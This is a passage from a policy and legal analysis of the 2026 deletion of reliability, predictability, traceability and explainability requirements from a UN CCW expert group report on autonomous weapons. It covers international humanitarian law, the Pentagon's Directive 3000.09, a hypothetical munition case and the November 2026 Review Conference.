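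Independent companies could do some of this work. But Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that supply and demand for such services are both limited in Britain. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for a trusted assurance market and a ministry that understands what it is buying. Assessors paid by the supplier would have an incentive to be lenient, so it would be better for the buyer to choose and pay them.

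Goussac and Boulanin also want states to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and test protocols. They propose that governments discuss procurement internationally. UNODA's programme for the expert group's March 2026 session listed a briefing by Goussac on the report. Published expectations would let outsiders judge a government's standards, but not whether its weapons meet them.

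### Why outsiders can see so little

Governments have real reasons for secrecy. An enemy with a copy of the network could search on a computer for patterns that hide a launcher, without observing any real strikes that missed. A list of known weaknesses would make even that search unnecessary, and the training images may reveal what a country's satellites and drones can detect.

Suppliers also protect their models because rivals could copy them, so even the buyer may not have the weights. A tester without the weights can still submit images, read the scores and cover parts of a picture, but cannot run the verification programs from the competition or a monitor that reads the network's internal values, because both need the network itself.

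Other states have the least access to the system. Inspectors can count missiles, but two munitions that look identical may contain different networks, and a technician can replace the software soon after the inspectors leave. A demonstration on a test range is little better, because the host chooses the conditions.

Fingerprints could help a little. A state could publish the fingerprint of each approved version without revealing the network. After a disputed strike, it could let an agreed investigator privately check the archived software against the fingerprint and rerun the classification. A match would show that nobody had altered the archived copy since publication. Confirming that the exploded munition had carried that version would be harder. The munition's last radio message could include the fingerprint, but the state under investigation would have built the transmitter and would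 hold the only copy of the message.

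## Do the law of war and national rules already require this?

The law of war and national rules already require some of this. The law of war forbids attacking with a weapon if the user cannot foresee its effects well enough to aim it and limit the harm, which rules out wholly unpredictable weapons. But it sets no level of reliability, has few rules on how engineers design or test a weapon, and does not clearly require anyone to record what the weapon did. American military policy covers most of what subparagraph 39(c) recommended and has stricter testing requirements, though the Pentagon can rewrite that policy, and in June 2026 the president ordered it to do so.

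### A duty to understand weapons?

The United States argued in Geneva that the law of war contains no norm requiring states to understand their weapons in the abstract. This is correct as a description of the treaties' wording. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with the most detailed rules on attacks, has no article on predictability or reliability.

Obeying a rule can require knowledge that isn't written into the rule. A driver with a broken speedometer must still keep to the speed limit, and can hardly do so without some way of judging speed. But keeping that car parked doesn't break the speed limit, so a government that wants a working speedometer in every car needs a separate rule. Subparagraph 39(c) was like the speedometer rule, though it was only a recommendation. The protocol's rules on attacks are more like the speed limit, and its rule on legal review is more like a vehicle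 inspection.

The protocol binds the states that have joined it, including Russia, China and Britain. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel and Türkiye have not joined. Membership matters less for the rules on attacks because they are also customary law, which binds every party to an armed conflict, as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out.

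### What a legal review has to find out

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to "determine" whether the weapon is lawful. In the ICRC's view, reviewers must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected use. The ICRC concludes that an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable, because otherwise reviewers could not anticipate how it will operate.

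Predictability follows fairly directly from that duty. Lawyers reviewing the munition that targets rocket launchers have to compare what it will attack with what the law allows, and they cannot do that without knowing what it will attack besides launchers.

It is less clear that the munition has to be explainable. If trials had shown which vehicles it confuses with launchers, the reviewers could restrict its use accordingly. They would need to know why it makes that mistake mainly if the army wanted to use it somewhere the trials had not covered.

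The ICRC also cites a passage from the expert group's work in 2021, under which reviewers should fully understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The passage comes from a Chair's draft of possible recommendations, so it is evidence of what delegates were considering but not of what states agreed.

Article 36 lets each state decide how to conduct its reviews, including who does them, which tests they need and how much evidence is enough. No outside body has to approve the result. States do not have to publish their reviews or even disclose that they conduct them, so outsiders cannot reliably count how many states conduct reviews. A review based only on the manufacturer's claims could hardly "determine" whether a weapon is lawful, but the article sets no minimum for testing or evidence.

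For states outside the protocol, the ICRC relies on the first article of the four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. The ICRC infers that every party to a conflict must find out whether it can use its weapons lawfully. This is reasonable, since a state that never checks cannot ensure that its weapons are used lawfully. But this duty is even less specific than Article 36 and does not prescribe a formal review.

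### When a weapon changes after its review

A review applies to the version of the weapon that the lawyers examined. The ICRC holds that states must conduct a new review if a modification alters how a weapon functions or affects its results, for example when machine learning changes how it selects targets.

Russia's reason for wanting to delete the paragraph on modifications unexpectedly supports this view. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Russia said the idea of a legal review already covered modifications, so it apparently accepted the duty to review them even though it opposed the wording.

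The United States proposed deleting the paragraph or replacing it with a narrower test. Under that test, states should review a modification if it could make every use of the weapon unlawful or substantially change the circumstances in which its use is lawful. This is sensible in principle, because a new engine, for example, seldom raises a legal question. But an army that followed the American wording would have to test each retrained version of a neural network just to decide whether it needs legal review.

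If a munition changes its own neural network in flight, a legal review of the starting version establishes very little. Lawyers could still examine limits that the learning cannot alter, such as a fixed boundary and a maximum number of attacks. They would then have to decide whether the weapon would be lawful within those limits even if it became much worse at recognizing targets. It might be lawful over a closed military range at sea, but almost certainly not near a town.

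### Indiscriminate weapons and attacks

Under Article 51(4), an attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military target, or if it uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A related customary rule bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that they could not be used lawfully in the circumstances they were intended for.

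The ban on the weapon therefore concerns its design and normal use, and the ban on the attack what one commander does on one occasion. In an earlier example, about 2% of the vehicles the munition picked out in a desert valley were civilian, compared with 69% around a city. The weapon is not necessarily unlawful, because a commander can direct it at launchers in the valley, but using it around the city would very probably be an indiscriminate attack.

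The ICRC gives a similar example, in which a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a type of troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The ICRC considers that attack indiscriminate, and says the same of an attack where the commander does not know whether anything besides military vehicles could trigger a strike, or what else could. It compares using a weapon without this knowledge to "blind firing".

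On this reading, the law already contains a fairly specific duty of predictability. Users must know what kinds of object the weapon may mistake for its target in the place where they use it, and they must understand its sensors and how it reacts to deception. The ICRC compares this with laser-guided bombs, whose users need to know how smoke affects the laser. The American argument is weakest here, because commanders cannot meet the duty by being careful if nobody has that knowledge about the weapon their government has given them.

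Even so, the duty applies only to attacks, and the law sets no numerical standard for it. Unguided rockets often miss, but armies can lawfully fire them at a large base on an empty plain. A weapon could fall well short of "adequately reliable" and a commander could still direct it at a military target.

The ICRC goes further on complex swarms, concluding that those using machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature. It says people can know a swarm's performance only as probabilities linked to expected conditions, and it doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects.

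That argument would also rule out artillery, which the law does not ban, because gunners too know only the probability that a shell will land within a given distance of its target. A better reason for suspicion is that a recogniser's error rate can rise sharply on unfamiliar ground, whereas a gun's scatter stays much the same from one field to the next. A state can partly deal with this by testing the weapon in the kind of place where it plans to fight. Elsewhere in the paper, the ICRC asks only that users predict effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", which is close to the "adequately" that several governments wanted in 39(c).

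### What commanders have to do before an attack

Article 57's rule on precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Commanders must decide based on the information reasonably available to them.

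States disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, which affects when commanders need the information. The ICRC regards each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It says this is partly because no person can make a legal assessment after activation, and partly because the CCW's amended protocol on mines applies several of the rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, not when it explodes. On this view, the commander's advance judgement has to cover the weapon's whole area and flight time.

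If the attack began only at the moment of the strike, the duty to verify the target would arise when software alone was acting. The international lawyer Aurel Sari accepts that a machine may carry out the final check, but only if commanders can anticipate how it will do so, so his position also depends on the weapon being predictable.

The word "feasible" gives states considerable discretion. Suppose a brigade receives the munition during an enemy advance, with a two-page leaflet about it. Its commander may have no better information and no time to get any. Article 57 requires the commander to do what is practicable that day, but it does not oblige the officials who bought the munition to have tested it better or provided more information about it.

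According to the ICRC, an army cannot excuse a failure to take precautions by arguing that its autonomous weapon made them impossible, if another available weapon would have allowed them. If the brigade has a guided shell and an observer who can see the target and call off the strike, the rules on precautions may require the commander to use the shell. It is therefore hard to choose a badly understood weapon lawfully when a better-understood one is available. If none is available, the commander still has to judge whether to attack at all.

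### Would 39(c) have added a new duty?

In its August working paper, the ICRC wrote that 39(c) and the neighbouring ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects "reflects and operationalizes" the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It also proposed additions, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, so that the text would do more than restate existing law, but 39(c) was not among them. The ICRC evidently regarded 39(c) as a way of putting existing law into practice.

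In its longer position paper, the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits on design and use follow from existing law, and it recommends a new treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. This recommendation is consistent with the ICRC's reading of existing law, because a treaty can codify an existing rule to make it clearer. But a government that reads the rule more narrowly can reasonably reply that codifying the ICRC's reading would give it a duty it does not think it has.

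Whether 39(c) set a new standard depends on what "adequately reliable" means, which the draft did not settle. The standard was new only if the phrase means more than reliable enough for lawful attacks. If it means just that, 39(c) recommended that states make sure, before fielding a weapon, that it is as reliable as their commanders will need it to be when they use it. That recommendation would still have reached officials and engineers whom the rules on attacks hardly touch.

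Traceability has the weakest basis in existing law. Pakistan told the expert group that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. The United States objected that the paragraph on internal investigation mechanisms presented good practice as an obligation, according to the same United Nations transcript. Even if Pakistan is right, a duty to investigate does not oblige an army to build weapons that transmit images and scores before impact. Investigators can question witnesses and examine wreckage, but neither will show how the software classified a truck.

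Earlier weapons treaties support both sides. In 1907 states agreed that certain naval contact mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions from its ban, but only if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. States evidently did not think that the general rules already contained these design standards, which supports the American reading. But the same treaties show that adding technical standards to the law of war is normal.

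### The Pentagon's own directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies to everyone in the department who develops, buys, tests or uses autonomous weapons. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, so its testing rules apply to many AI-guided drones that 39(c) would not have covered. The directive does not cover mines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

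Section 3 requires every covered system to go through "rigorous" verification and validation of its hardware and software, and "realistic" testing during development and under operational conditions. The tests must include analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, and are meant to ensure that weapons work as anticipated against enemies who adapt. By August the testing provision in the Geneva text no longer contained the word "realistic".

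The rules still apply after the first round of operational tests. When developers change a system, testers have to check that its critical safety features have not degraded and look for new operating states. The part of the military that owns the weapon has to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. This is a sensible response to distribution shift, but it depends on someone noticing changes such as new lorries or tarpaulins on launchers.

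For AI systems, testers also have to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data, which is a more unusual requirement. This helps an army correct a dangerous error, but each correction also produces a version supported by less evidence.

The directive contains a counterpart to each of the four properties in the original passage, though not always an exact one.

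| Property | Closest requirement in the directive | How it differs from the Geneva passage |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Weapons "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions | Tests have to provide sufficient confidence of this |
| Reliability | Tests establish reliability to a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended attack | The directive says what the level should depend on |
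| Traceability | Staff can audit AI methods, data sources and documentation | No clear requirement for a record of each strike |
| Explainability | Technologies and data sources "explainable by relevant personnel" | It covers the technology in general, not each classification |

The directive's entry on reliability is better drafted than anything the expert group discussed. It lets testers accept more errors from a munition over open sea than from one near a town. The directive's definition of failure also states that minimising failure means reducing it to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking.

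None of this sets a numerical standard. The directive makes one senior official responsible for overseeing research that includes setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself. Words such as "rigorous", "appropriate" and "sufficient" leave much to the judgment of the people who approve the test plan.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already required rigorous verification and realistic testing, and these measures had to "ensure" that weapons work as intended. Under the 2023 revision, they have to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the think tank CNAS, called this a softer requirement. It is also more accurate about what testing can show. Türkiye and France later requested the same kind of change in Geneva.

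### Who can approve, waive or inspect

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials check that there are plans to test the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions. Before fielding, they check the results. Lawyers must complete a preliminary review for the first approval and a full one for the second. A later version needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved.

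The deputy defence secretary can waive this senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing rules in Section 3, so the services would still have to test the weapon. But senior officials would not have to check whether the tests were good enough, even though the pressure to skip some tests is greatest in urgent cases.

Some weapons do not need the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles and ships against incoming attacks. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the military intends it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The Geneva description is instead based on what a weapon can do. A drone that can find its own targets could therefore be autonomous under the Geneva description but semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Commanders need approval to switch to autonomous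 use. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

The public can read the directive but see very little of how the military applies it. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review, according to a report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to tell civil society groups whether any had, saying he could not comment on individual systems. Outsiders could not tell whether no weapon had needed the review or the reviews were secret, which makes it hard to credit the directive for the weapons the United States has fielded or held back.

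### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the new version every year. In its statement *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the US privacy group EPIC regarded the memorandum's assurances about rights and civil liberties as lip service. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as central to an argument in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards.

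The memorandum requires national security agencies to assure that their AI is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to test, evaluate, verify and validate it. It does not tell the Pentagon to drop its testing rules. Its definition of reliability is nearly the standard engineering one, and its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, that is harder to achieve than anything in 39(c), because in the experiments on AI recognisers, performance fell most in unfamiliar conditions.

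The memorandum does not define predictability, traceability or explainability. It also criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A revised directive that followed it closely would probably keep the requirements for reliability and testing. The senior review looks more at risk, because someone could easily describe two rounds of approval by three officials as a barrier.

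The 90 days ended on Thursday 3 September, the day the United States told the expert group that it would prefer to delete 39(c). By late September the government had not published a new version, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the *Washington Post* report. In the same summary, 凤凰网 noted that several of the directive's provisions resembled what diplomats had cut in Geneva.

The memorandum also set a 120-day deadline (3 October) for standard methods of testing national security AI. Officials have to publish these methods only "where appropriate", so the most useful document for judging a weapon's reliability may stay secret. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses the policy, which places accountability within the chain of command and not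 with outside regulators.

Congress could make some of this harder to change. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with rules on autonomous weapons and military AI that emphasise human judgement and responsibility. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill also largely endorses the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons and urges it to "maximize uses" of the technology. If enacted, the bill would bind the defence secretary in a way that the secretary's own directive does not, but committee approval alone does not make it law.

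### Other governments and the force of each rule

Britain has written similar ideas into policy in JSP 936, and NATO has done so in its 2021 principles. Russia, China and Israel relied mainly on existing law or national discretion in the Geneva debates. Russia objected to a "must" in the paragraph on internal investigations because it thought the wording dictated domestic matters to states. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* lists all three, along with Britain, India and others, as having consistently resisted calls for a binding treaty since 2014. A country that opposes a treaty may still have internal rules, but outsiders can compare them with 39(c) only if its government publishes them.

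The table sets out how much force each of the main rules has.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Who can waive or change it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, legal review | Parties to Additional Protocol I | No single official; a state can leave the treaty | The state itself, often in secret |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Every party to an armed conflict | Nobody | Commanders beforehand; investigators or courts afterwards |
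| Precautions in attack | Those who plan or decide on attacks | Nobody, though "feasible" leaves room for judgement | The same |
| Directive 3000.09, testing | The US military | The Pentagon, by revising the directive | Its own testers |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | The US military, with exemptions | The deputy defence secretary, in urgent need | Senior officials, with no published results |
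| June 2026 memorandum | US national security agencies | The president | The agencies; one annex is classified |
| Subparagraph 39(c), had it survived | Nobody, since it was a recommendation | Each state could disregard it | Each state |

The strictest legal rules apply to attacks and let each state decide how to engineer its weapons. National policies contain the most detailed engineering rules, but a government can change its policy without other states' agreement.

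### Why oppose abroad what the Pentagon requires at home?

The United States asked the expert group to delete a recommendation that was weaker than the US directive. It also opposed the paragraph on reviewing modified weapons, even though the directive requires legal reviews of modifications.

The best defence of this position is that a government can follow a practice without wanting it in an international text. The Pentagon can revise its directive when technology changes or a war makes the rules inconvenient. A recommendation in Geneva might become treaty language that the United States could change only with other governments' consent. The American delegation repeatedly distinguished law from good practice, and its offer to add reliability to the sentence on testing fits this explanation. It was willing to recommend that states measure reliability, but not that their weapons have the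 properties listed in 39(c).

The timing also makes the position easier to understand. On the day the delegation had to respond to the revised passage, the directive was due for replacement, so diplomats would have had good reason not to endorse wording that their own defence department might be about to abandon. This is an inference, since neither the delegation's recorded statements on 39(c) nor the memorandum mentions such a link.

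Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch gave a less technical explanation in the *Washington Post* report. As NV relays it, she said the American team included lawyers "prepared to defend U.S. military autonomy". On 30 September the defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo calls for it to begin operating by October 2027. Its mission is partly to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned capabilities, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). These plans are consistent with a wish for freedom to move quickly, but they are weak evidence about the reasons for deleting 39(c), because a military can want drones quickly and still test them properly.

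The first argument against the American position is that subparagraph 39(c) used the word "should" and so would have bound nobody. Its September version asked only for "adequate" reliability. A military that followed Directive 3000.09 would already have done nearly everything in it, except perhaps keep a record of each strike. The June memorandum says that America's competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. A shared recommendation would have given Washington a standard for criticizing them, and would have required little change from the American military while the directive stayed in force.

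The difficulty would have come later, if the United States decided to loosen the directive, because allies and critics could then have pointed to an international text it had accepted. A wish to keep that choice open explains the American position better than any objection to reliable weapons, and it is compatible with the delegation's legal arguments. The directive is also a poor substitute for 39(c), because the United States could weaken it and would most need an outside standard if it did.

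## What is left without a rule, and could the requirements return?

The adopted report does not recommend that an autonomous weapon work reliably or leave a usable record of its strikes. In November 2026 the CCW's parties gave the expert group two more years to write an instrument. The deleted words can return during that work only if no party objects.

### One munition, with the subparagraph and without it

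Suppose a foreign company sells a small state at war 400 of the munitions that hunt rocket launchers. The state has joined Additional Protocol I but has no weapons test range and no equivalent of the Pentagon's directive. Four months later, the company retrains the recogniser because the enemy has started covering its launchers. The army then moves the munitions from dry, thinly populated country to an irrigated farming valley, where one dives on a truck loaded with pipes and kills the driver.

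The table uses the last version of subparagraph 39(c), from 3 September. The fourth column contains only recommendations.

| Step | Existing law requires | The adopted report advises | 39(c) would have added | Nobody asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A legal review | A weapon whose capabilities and limits people can understand | A weapon that is adequately reliable, predictable and traceable | Comparable figures from rival sellers |
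| First test | Enough knowledge to complete the review | Testing, including simulations | A reason to reject a weapon that does badly | A minimum number of trials, or outside testers |
| Update | Probably a new review, if target selection changes | Nothing specific, since delegates cut the paragraph on modifications | The same properties in the new version | New trials before release |
| New region | Feasible precautions and no indiscriminate attacks | Limits on targets, area, duration and scale | Behaviour that people can foresee in the new place | A list of the regions that the tests cover |
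| Strike | The same rules on attacks | A way to stop or disable the weapon, where feasible | Nothing new at that moment | An automatic abort in unfamiliar conditions |
| Investigation | An inquiry into credible allegations of serious violations, on Pakistan's reading | Accountability of people, not machines | Records from which to reconstruct the strike | Access for outsiders, or a halt in use until someone finds the cause |

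The trouble starts when the buyer chooses a munition. Two companies bid, and each has tested its munition on 1,000 launchers and 1,000 trucks. The first advertises that 98% of the vehicles its munition identified as launchers were launchers. The second advertises that its munition classified 90% of all vehicles correctly. The second munition mistook only 0.5% of the trucks for launchers, compared with 2% for the first, but the first sounds safer because its advertised figure is higher. The second scored lower because it missed about a fifth of the launchers. A buyer with its own engineers would ask for the underlying counts, but this buyer may not know to ask.

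The country happens to choose the second munition. Its army then borrows an aircraft, flies the camera over 400 trucks on its own roads, and finds two mistakes, an error rate of 0.5% that matches the company's figure. The army has done what the adopted report's provision on testing recommends. Under 39(c), somebody would also have had to decide whether that rate was adequate for the army's intended use, though they could still have decided that it was.

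The update and the move are more dangerous together than either is alone. Suppose the retrained network attacks more covered vehicles of every kind, so that its false-alarm rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, and that a flight passes ten trucks in the dry country but 100 in the valley. If the errors are independent, the chance that the munition takes at least one truck for a launcher during a full flight is:

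| | Dry country, 10 trucks | Farming valley, 100 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 5% | 39% |
| Retrained version | 18% | 87% |

The company knows that it changed the network, and the army's staff know about the traffic in the valley, but no rule expressly requires either of them to consider the two facts together. The commander has to take feasible precautions, but can't take the new version's error rate into account if nobody has measured it. A recommendation that the weapon be predictable would have given the defence ministry a reason to measure the error rate before the move.

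The strike is not automatically a violation, because a commander who took every feasible precaution and relied on the information reasonably available may have acted lawfully even though a civilian was killed. 39(c) would not have changed that. It would mainly have affected the information available before the strike and the investigation after it.

Investigators need a transmitted image to tell the army whether its other munitions will attack the next load of pipes. With that image, they could find a recognition error within a day and warn every crew, and that warning matters more to the people in the valley than who is to blame.

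All of this assumes that the state would have followed 39(c). It could have ignored it at every step without breaking any law.

### The gaps that the deletion left

The case shows that there is no shared performance standard, even a vague one. "Adequately reliable" was a weak standard, but it would have let a parliament or an ally ask what the weapon was adequately reliable for and expect an answer.

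States also share no expectation that a weapon will leave records good enough to reconstruct a strike. This gap is wider, because little else in the text addresses the problem. The report rules out shifting responsibility to a machine, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site. But that principle is hard to apply without a record of the strike.

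Buyers also lack a common reference, which hurts small states most. The United States can write its own test rules and make suppliers follow them. A state that buys 400 munitions and has no test range mostly takes what the seller offers. A text that 128 parties had accepted would have given that state requirements to cite in its tender. The help would have been limited, because 39(c) named properties without saying how to measure them, so competing bidders could all have claimed to meet it.

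The September cuts did not cause the other gaps in the case. No draft of 39(c) contained a numerical threshold, so 0.5% and 2% could both have counted as adequate. None gave foreign inspectors access to the weapon, its software or the test results. There was no penalty for a state that fielded a bad weapon or for a company that sold one, and no compensation for the driver's family.

### Was much lost?

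Defenders of the adopted report have mostly praised what it kept. When the Chair presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week, he called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the United Nations transcript. He said the risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Britain called the report a significant milestone.

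One can argue from what they and others said that losing 39(c) was unimportant, though neither of them argued this. The passage would have bound nobody, it used terms the text did not define, and each state would have judged its own weapons. Much of its content remains elsewhere, as Utrecht University pointed out before the cuts. A ministry that takes the provisions on understanding and testing seriously will learn most of what it needs to know about predictability.

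The argument works less well for reliability, since understanding that a weapon is unreliable doesn't make it more reliable, and it hardly works at all for traceability. The American offer to move "reliability" into the provision on testing apparently wasn't adopted, because Human Rights Watch lists reliability, with no exception, among the terms removed from the final version.

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC both think the loss was serious. Human Rights Watch lists the four terms among several losses, including the narrowing of the text from all international law to the law of war. It still considers the result a "sufficient foundation" for treaty negotiations, so it evidently thinks the damage can be repaired. The ICRC was harsher in a working paper for the Review Conference. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the ICRC wrote that the expert group could not agree on the substance of any prohibitions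 or restrictions and only confirmed general principles of the law of war.

Austria told the preparatory meeting that states need legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". It was speaking about autonomous weapons in general, but the invented buyer faces the same problem. Before the last session, Belgium warned delegations against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, and said the talks had to produce something with a real-world effect.

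Another argument is that international standards can influence governments that never accept them. The United States did not join the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, but in 2014 it limited its use of them to the Korean peninsula. It dropped that limit in 2020, so the treaty's influence was real but fragile. A "should" in an expert group's report would probably have had less influence than a treaty that most countries had joined.

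The strongest reason to think that something was lost is that the Review Conference endorsed the report's elements and made them the starting point for the next two years of work. Supporters of 39(c) therefore have to get it back into the text, and any single party can block them.

### What the Review Conference decided

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. According to Stanciuc (2026), who relays reports by *Politico* and NPR in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, negotiators did most of the work in informal talks, partly to get around Russia's veto, and Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. Negotiators announced a deal at 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

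The final document gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to write, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature". 日本時事新聞 compares the decision with what governments had proposed:

| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
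| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states replied, in effect, that the remaining disagreements should be negotiated and that another round of discussion would not settle them.

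*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened overnight. The account is partisan, because Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the talks were closed. According to Løvold, a clear majority had earlier in the week backed a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday night, the text changed from a "protocol" to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, it still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by 3.30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

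Two EU diplomats told *Politico* that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel had resisted binding rules alongside Russia and the United States, as Stanciuc reports. France wanted a hybrid document, and Germany an "international instrument" that need not be a protocol. On the other side, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's mid-conference count of supporters. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

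Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half empty, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The outcome is a step forward from the last mandate. Under the 2023 decision, which the United Nations (2025) reproduces in a report on a later meeting, the group only had to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. Now it has to write the instrument itself, but in 20 days of meetings, ten fewer than it spent on the elements. The parties will still have to decide in 2028 whether the result will be binding.

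### Could the deleted words come back?

Nothing reported about the mandate rules out the return of these requirements. The expert group's recommendation left future discussions open, so the omission in September does not settle what a later text may contain. The mandate covers how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, what measures would help states carry out that law, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. What commanders must be able to foresee fits under the application of existing law, while reliability and records fit under the measures to carry it out.

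The most prominent proposal is a ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC has recommended one since May 2021, and RCRC Conference (2022), a report on a Red Cross and Red Crescent meeting, found significant support among states for the ICRC's recommendations. The ICRC again listed this ban among the issues a protocol should settle in its November working paper. Such a ban would be stronger than 39(c) in one way, because it would forbid the worst weapons outright. But it would do little for the driver in the valley. A munition with a known error rate of 2% might well count as predictable, and the ban would not require anyone to transmit an image before impact.

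Supporters could also rewrite the passage to answer the objections from September. One possible wording is that states should use an autonomous weapon only where test results show that it can reliably tell its intended targets from other objects likely to be present, and should keep records detailed enough to reconstruct each attack. This would tie reliability to the rule on distinction, as the United States had asked, and address part of Israel's complaint by specifying what the records are for. It would also drop "predictable" and "explainable", the hardest words to define.

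Redrafting the requirements would help only with governments that objected to the wording. Russia said it wanted definitions, and offering them when the group meets on 1 March 2027 would test that. The United States had a "more fundamental concern" with the passage, and in November it still opposed any new legal limits. It might accept a recommendation in a non-binding document more readily than a clause that could end up in a protocol. Supporters of a treaty may therefore have to choose between restoring the requirements soon in a non-binding document and holding out for a binding one.

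### The General Assembly and a treaty outside the convention

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a decision. On 29 October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a draft resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to five with nine abstentions, 日本時事新聞 reports. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Three weeks later the parties did not move to negotiations.

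The Assembly can do more than urge. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and within days the Assembly adopted the same treaty by vote. It could open its own negotiations on autonomous weapons, but the October text left the matter with the CCW. The 163 votes are a poor guide to how many states would join a treaty, since voting for talks in Geneva commits a government to very little.

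A group of willing states could instead negotiate on its own, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold argues that states serious about the problem will now have to leave the CCW. Campaigners were already saying that a separate process might be needed when the previous Review Conference failed in 2021, according to Amnesty International UK, but five years later the talks were still in Geneva. Governments in Latin America and Africa have issued joint statements calling for regulation, as Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* notes, but these fall far short of a draft treaty.

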